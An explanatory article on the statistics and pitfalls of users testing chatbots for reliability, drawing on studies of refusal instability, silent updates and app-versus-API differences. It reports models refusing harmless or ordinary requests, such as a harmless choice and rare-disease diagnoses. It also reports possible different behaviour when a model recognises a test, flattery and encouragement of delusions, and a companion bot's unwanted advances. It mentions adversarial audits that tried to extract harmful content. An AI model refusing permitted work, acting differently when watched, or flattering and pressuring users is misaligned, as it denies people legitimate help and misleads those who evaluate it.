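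Asking the chatbot whether counting is difficult for it is unlikely to help. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports an experiment in which models' ratings of question difficulty predicted their own errors barely better than chance, even for GPT-5. Barkan and colleagues found only somewhat more encouraging results on programming tasks.

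The best way for a user to find out whether a chatbot can count the names on a guest list is to test it on lists they have already counted. The test lists should be about as long as the real one, since five names would be too easy, and have the same layout. The chatbot should also have the same tools available. If it gets the first list wrong, the user has reason to distrust its counting but has learned little about its calculus. For a single guest list, it is simpler to paste the names into a spreadsheet, one per row, and read off the last row number.

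## How much can a user's own tests establish?

A single wrong answer shows that a chatbot can fail, but a run of right answers only puts an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a court case knows that it can do so, but one who checks 20 citations and finds them all correct can rule out only fairly high error rates.

### What does an unbroken run of successes prove?

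Suppose a chatbot fails each test with probability p, and the result of one test doesn't affect the next. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a run of successes rules out any failure rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that remains possible:

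p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For long runs, p is roughly 3/n. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Shortcut (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

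After 20 successes, the chatbot could still be wrong up to about one time in seven. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successes, more than most people would have the patience to check. Participants in Tolsdorf and colleagues' study trusted the chatbot more after about two conversations each. After two conversations without a problem, up to 78% of conversations could still contain one.

The best guess at the failure rate is lower than the upper limit of 13.9%. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, then after 20 successes the chance that the next answer is wrong is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. That figure is useful for deciding whether the chatbot is worth using at all, but someone deciding whether to stop checking drug doses has more reason to care about the upper limit.

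A single failure is weak evidence of how often a chatbot fails. If a chatbot gets 19 of 20 answers right, failure rates from about 0.3% to 21.6% are plausible by the same 5% standard. A chatbot that a user abandons after one absurd mistake may make such a mistake once in 300 answers.

### How many answers does it take to check a claimed accuracy?

Users may also want to test a specific claim, such as a company's statement that its chatbot is right 90% of the time. Suppose the true figure is 80%. The user wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting the claim if it is true, and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the accuracy is really 80%. The standard formula for the number of answers to check is

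n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% targets. The user would check about 70 answers and reject the claim if 12 or more are wrong. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time makes at least that many errors in about 4% of such tests, and one that is right 80% of the time does so in about 77%.

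With 20 answers, the user would have to see five errors before rejecting the claim, and would catch the less accurate chatbot only 37% of the time. The user would need to check about 250 answers to tell 85% accuracy from 90%, and nearly 1,500 to tell 88% from 90%. Personal experience can therefore expose a bad chatbot quickly, but it is a poor way to choose between two good ones.

### Why do real tests prove less?

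These calculations assume that each test provides fresh information, but people often test a chatbot by rewording the same few questions. If it knows when a treaty was signed, it will probably give the right date however the user asks. Suppose a user asks 20 questions in five wordings each, and the results for different wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5 (0 would mean they are unrelated, and 1 that they always agree). The 100 answers are then worth about as much as

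100 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 33

independent tests. If all 100 are right, the failure rate could still be nearly 9%, compared with 3% for 100 unrelated questions. More rewording soon stops helping. At this correlation, 20 questions can never be worth more than 40 independent tests, even with a thousand wordings of each.

Asking new questions is usually a better use of time than repeating old ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) estimated how much earlier messages in a conversation affected refusals by Claude Opus 5. The margin of error was about 13 percentage points with 60 questions asked once each, but about 19 points with ten questions asked ten times each, even though the latter involved more conversations.

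Rewording can still reveal whether a chatbot is sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a harmless choice between a sure option and a gamble. In one version of the task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Two users who listed the options in different orders would probably reach opposite conclusions about whether it would do the task. Two slightly older models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, never refused.

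The questions in a test may also be easier than the ones the user asks later. People can most easily check answers they already know, and these often concern well-documented subjects. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of questions about common drugs wrong and 30% of questions about rare ones. A nurse who tests it on 20 common drugs has an 82% chance of seeing no errors. If a fifth of the nurse's later questions are about rare drugs, 6.8% of the later answers will be wrong, and nearly nine in ten of those errors will be about rare drugs, which the test left out.

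Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A famous riddle or an obvious trap doesn't look much like an ordinary request, so the model may answer it more carefully than it answers requests in the user's daily work. A user can't rule this out by reading the replies. Tests drawn from real work, in the user's normal wording, at least give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

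A test establishes even less when the user misses errors. If a user notices only half of a chatbot's errors, 20 apparent successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 28%, twice the limit for a user who notices every error.

### Is a refusal a fixed answer?

Chatbots' replies are partly random, so a model is better thought of as having some probability of refusing a request than as simply willing or unwilling. A model that refuses a request nine times in ten has a 73% chance of refusing it three times in a row, and a user who sees this could easily conclude that it always refuses. If two friends each make the request once, there is an 18% chance that one gets an answer and the other doesn't. They might attribute the difference to their accounts or their wording when it was due to chance.

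*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured this variation in four small open models. Each model received 876 harmful requests under 20 settings, combining four levels of randomness with five starting points for the random-number generator. Another language model judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or fully complied. For Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, the decision changed at least once for 32% of the requests. When a second judge classified the same replies, the figure was 27%, and the second judge's results for the four models ranged from 18% to 28%.

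A model that strongly favors one decision can still give a different one occasionally. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 replies won't be a refusal. In more than half of the cases where Llama's decision changed, at least 16 of the 20 replies still fell into the same category. Many changes were also between refusing and partly complying. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with a changed decision fell from 25% to 11% across the four models.

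Even with the randomness setting at zero, the decision changed for 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in how the hardware calculates and partly to the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. Decisions varied most where the rules were unclear. By Larsen's definition, 89% of requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 involving self-harm.

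An earlier study examined the effect of wording rather than chance. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) reworded each of 2,000 harmless requests in five ways and found that models of that time accepted some wordings and refused others with nearly the same meaning. Some models that refused often were fairly consistent, so a low refusal rate doesn't guarantee predictable behaviour.

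Newer and larger models also vary, though their refusals seem mostly stable. Jordan took requests that weren't classed as harmful but that a model had refused once, and sent each one to the same model four more times. The share that then got both refusals and answers was 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol, 10.1% for Opus 5 and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are rough because the two judges often disagreed about borderline replies. By the most generous count, the share was between 22% and 35% for all six models tested. Jordan's figures can't be compared directly with Larsen's, which came from harmful requests and more attempts at each.

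### How long does a test result stay valid?

A company can change a chatbot without renaming it or telling its users, so a test result may be out of date within weeks. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked such changes over the summer of 2025. About every two weeks, their system asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social and political subjects. The text of the articles stayed the same, so any change in refusals had to come from the models or from chance.

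Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two articles on abortion that it had previously repeated. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less than earlier models, but it had not announced either change. Dai and colleagues note that both coincided with prominent news stories, but they had no evidence of a connection.

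Each topic covered at most about ten articles, and the system asked for each article only once per round, so a few chance refusals could look like a new policy. To check, the researchers repeated some of the requests to GPT-4.1 100 times each:

| Wikipedia article | Before the repeat test | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
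| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker | Not refused | 0 |

The third article shows that single attempts can mislead. GPT-4.1 hadn't refused it in any earlier round but now refused it three times out of four. Either the model had changed, or it already tended to refuse the article and by chance hadn't done so in the earlier rounds. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals of abortion-related articles had probably increased. A user with only one attempt before and one after couldn't have reached that conclusion.

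Answers can change as abruptly as refusals. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Mainstream biology rejects the claim, so a good rating would be low. In late October 2025, the web version of xAI's Grok 4 gave ratings from 10 to 92. About two weeks later, with no documented change of version, it consistently gave 70 to 75. A user would have found it erratic or reliably wrong, depending on which month they tested it.

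A new version of a model can be worse than earlier ones at some tasks. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models distinguish harmless biology requests from ones that could also serve dangerous purposes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on this measure than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the risky requests. Users who relied on an older version for ordinary biology would have needed to test the new one separately.

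### Does a chatbot behave the same way everywhere?

The same model can behave differently in a chat app and through its API, the connection that lets other software use it. A company may add hidden instructions and filters to its app, while researchers often test through the API because they can automate their tests that way. Published results may therefore not describe the product most people use.

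In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the app and developer-access versions of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Research assistants graded every reply for behaviour such as flattery, encouraging a delusion or suggesting outside help. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through developer access as in the app, and the app version suggested outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app did somewhat worse. OpenAI offered these developer versions specifically so that people could test the models used in the app.

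The developer version of ChatGPT-5 also changed over time. In August 2025, it showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on the 14 scenarios. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. The August results came from an earlier project with a similar design, but Kirgis and colleagues used the same scenarios and automatic grader for the comparison, so the test itself is unlikely to explain the change.

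Refusals can differ just as sharply between the app and developer access, though the app is not always stricter. In Scarso and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.1 declined to rate the ethnonationalist claim in all 15 attempts on the web, but rated it 25 in all 20 attempts through developer access. GPT-5.1 Chat refused only through developer access, in 6 of 20 attempts in November 2025 and 3 of 20 the following February.

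Hidden instructions are one possible reason for such differences. Weidener and colleagues gave five models the same 36 biology requests with four different sets of background instructions. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for the others. Filters may also explain some differences. Jordan found that about half of Opus 5's refusals came from a filter instead of the model. A user who sees such a refusal learns something about the product but may learn nothing about the model.

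An app may also pass a request to a different model. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers when a request triggers Fable 5's safeguards. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found no sign of this through developer access, where all 1,945 refusals were labeled as Fable 5's. On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of the cases and Opus 4.8 refused none. If the app switches models as documented, a doctor using it could get an answer to a question that Fable 5 refuses through developer access, and might credit that answer to Fable 5.

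Users' own tests have an advantage over published ones because they measure the whole product, including any instructions, filters and substitute models. But someone who tests a chatbot on its website can't assume the same model will behave the same way inside a bank's customer-service tool.

### What do pooled reports and audits add?

Many people sharing their results can find failures that one person would almost certainly miss. If a chatbot makes a certain kind of mistake once in 1,000 answers, someone who checks 20 answers has a 2% chance of seeing it. If 1,000 people each check 20, they can expect to find about 20 examples between them. Researchers call this collective search for failures by ordinary users "everyday algorithm auditing". It also covers languages, jobs and personal circumstances that a small research team might not think to test.

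Such reports have uncovered real problems. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) cite an analysis of user reviews of the companion chatbot Replika, which documented unwanted sexual advances that continued after users told it to stop. This pattern is hard to recognise from one conversation, because a single user might take it for a glitch. Users' impressions can also be accurate. People on social media said ChatGPT-5 flattered them less than ChatGPT-4o, and Kirgis and colleagues found the same in their tests in the chat app.

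Like the Reddit posts about ChatGPT, pooled reports can't show how common failures are, because nobody counts the conversations that went well. Twenty screenshots of failures could come from 200 conversations or from 20 million. The reports also leave out mistakes that users didn't notice. They may come from different versions of the product, so a fault that users are still discussing may no longer exist.

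Researchers running a systematic audit avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance what to ask and counting every result. Steel and colleagues at McGill University tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI on six kinds of harm named in a proposed Canadian law. They ran 420 conversations in English and French, in which another language model tried to get harmful content. In about 35% of the conversations, the chatbot provided it in full. The rate was 2% for Claude Haiku through developer access, 5% for Meta AI's app, and 62% for Gemini through developer access. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

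The audit is less informative about any one weakness. Haiku's 60 conversations covered ten kinds of request in two languages, with three attempts at each. One failure in 60 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7.7% even if all the attempts were independent, and repeated attempts at the same request aren't. For a single request in one language, three refusals out of three are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

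Product differences also complicated the audit. ChatGPT failed in 62% of conversations through developer access and 38% in the app. The app mostly ran a smaller model than the one tested through developer access, and sometimes a more powerful one, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the app's extra safeguards and how much from the different models. In a policy memo on the same audit, Steel and colleagues report that a Gemini update left the overall failure rate roughly unchanged while some harms became more common and others less common. A stable overall rate can therefore hide a change in the category that matters to a particular user.

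Auditors also choose what to test, and they may not test what a user needs to know. The McGill team simulated a determined person who knew something about getting around a chatbot's refusals, rather than someone innocently asking for information. They used new accounts, while many people have accounts with stored memory of earlier conversations. And a chatbot that reliably refuses to help with violence may still give bad advice about pensions. An audit like this is a good reason to prefer one product over another for a teenager, but it is almost no help to an accountant deciding which answers to check.

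### What can a user learn from testing?

A user can learn most about a narrow, recurring task whose answers are easy to check. Suppose a bookkeeper wants a chatbot to copy the totals from scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The correct totals for last year's invoices are on file, so the bookkeeper can pick 60 of those invoices at random and compare the chatbot's totals with the records. If all 60 match, the error rate on invoices like these is probably below about 5%.

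The random choice matters because a person picking by hand might favour clean scans. The sample should also include many suppliers, since ten invoices with the same layout are partly repeats of one test. The bookkeeper should use the same app and instructions as in the real work. Refusals should be counted separately from wrong totals, which are harder to notice.

Whether 5% is good enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. With 1,000 invoices a year, 5% could mean about 50 wrong totals. If that is too many, the bookkeeper could test 300 invoices to bring the limit down to about ten a year, or keep checking the largest invoices by hand.

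Because the product may change, the bookkeeper also needs to keep checking a few new invoices, say ten a month chosen at random. If an update raises the error rate to 20%, the bookkeeper has an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake in the first month. If the rate rises only to 5%, the chance is 40% in the first month and about 95% over six months. Small monthly checks can therefore reveal a large increase in errors quickly, but a smaller one may go unnoticed for months.

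The result applies only to copying totals from these kinds of invoice. To find out whether the chatbot also gives reliable tax advice, the bookkeeper would need dozens of tax questions whose answers someone qualified had already confirmed, and few people have these.
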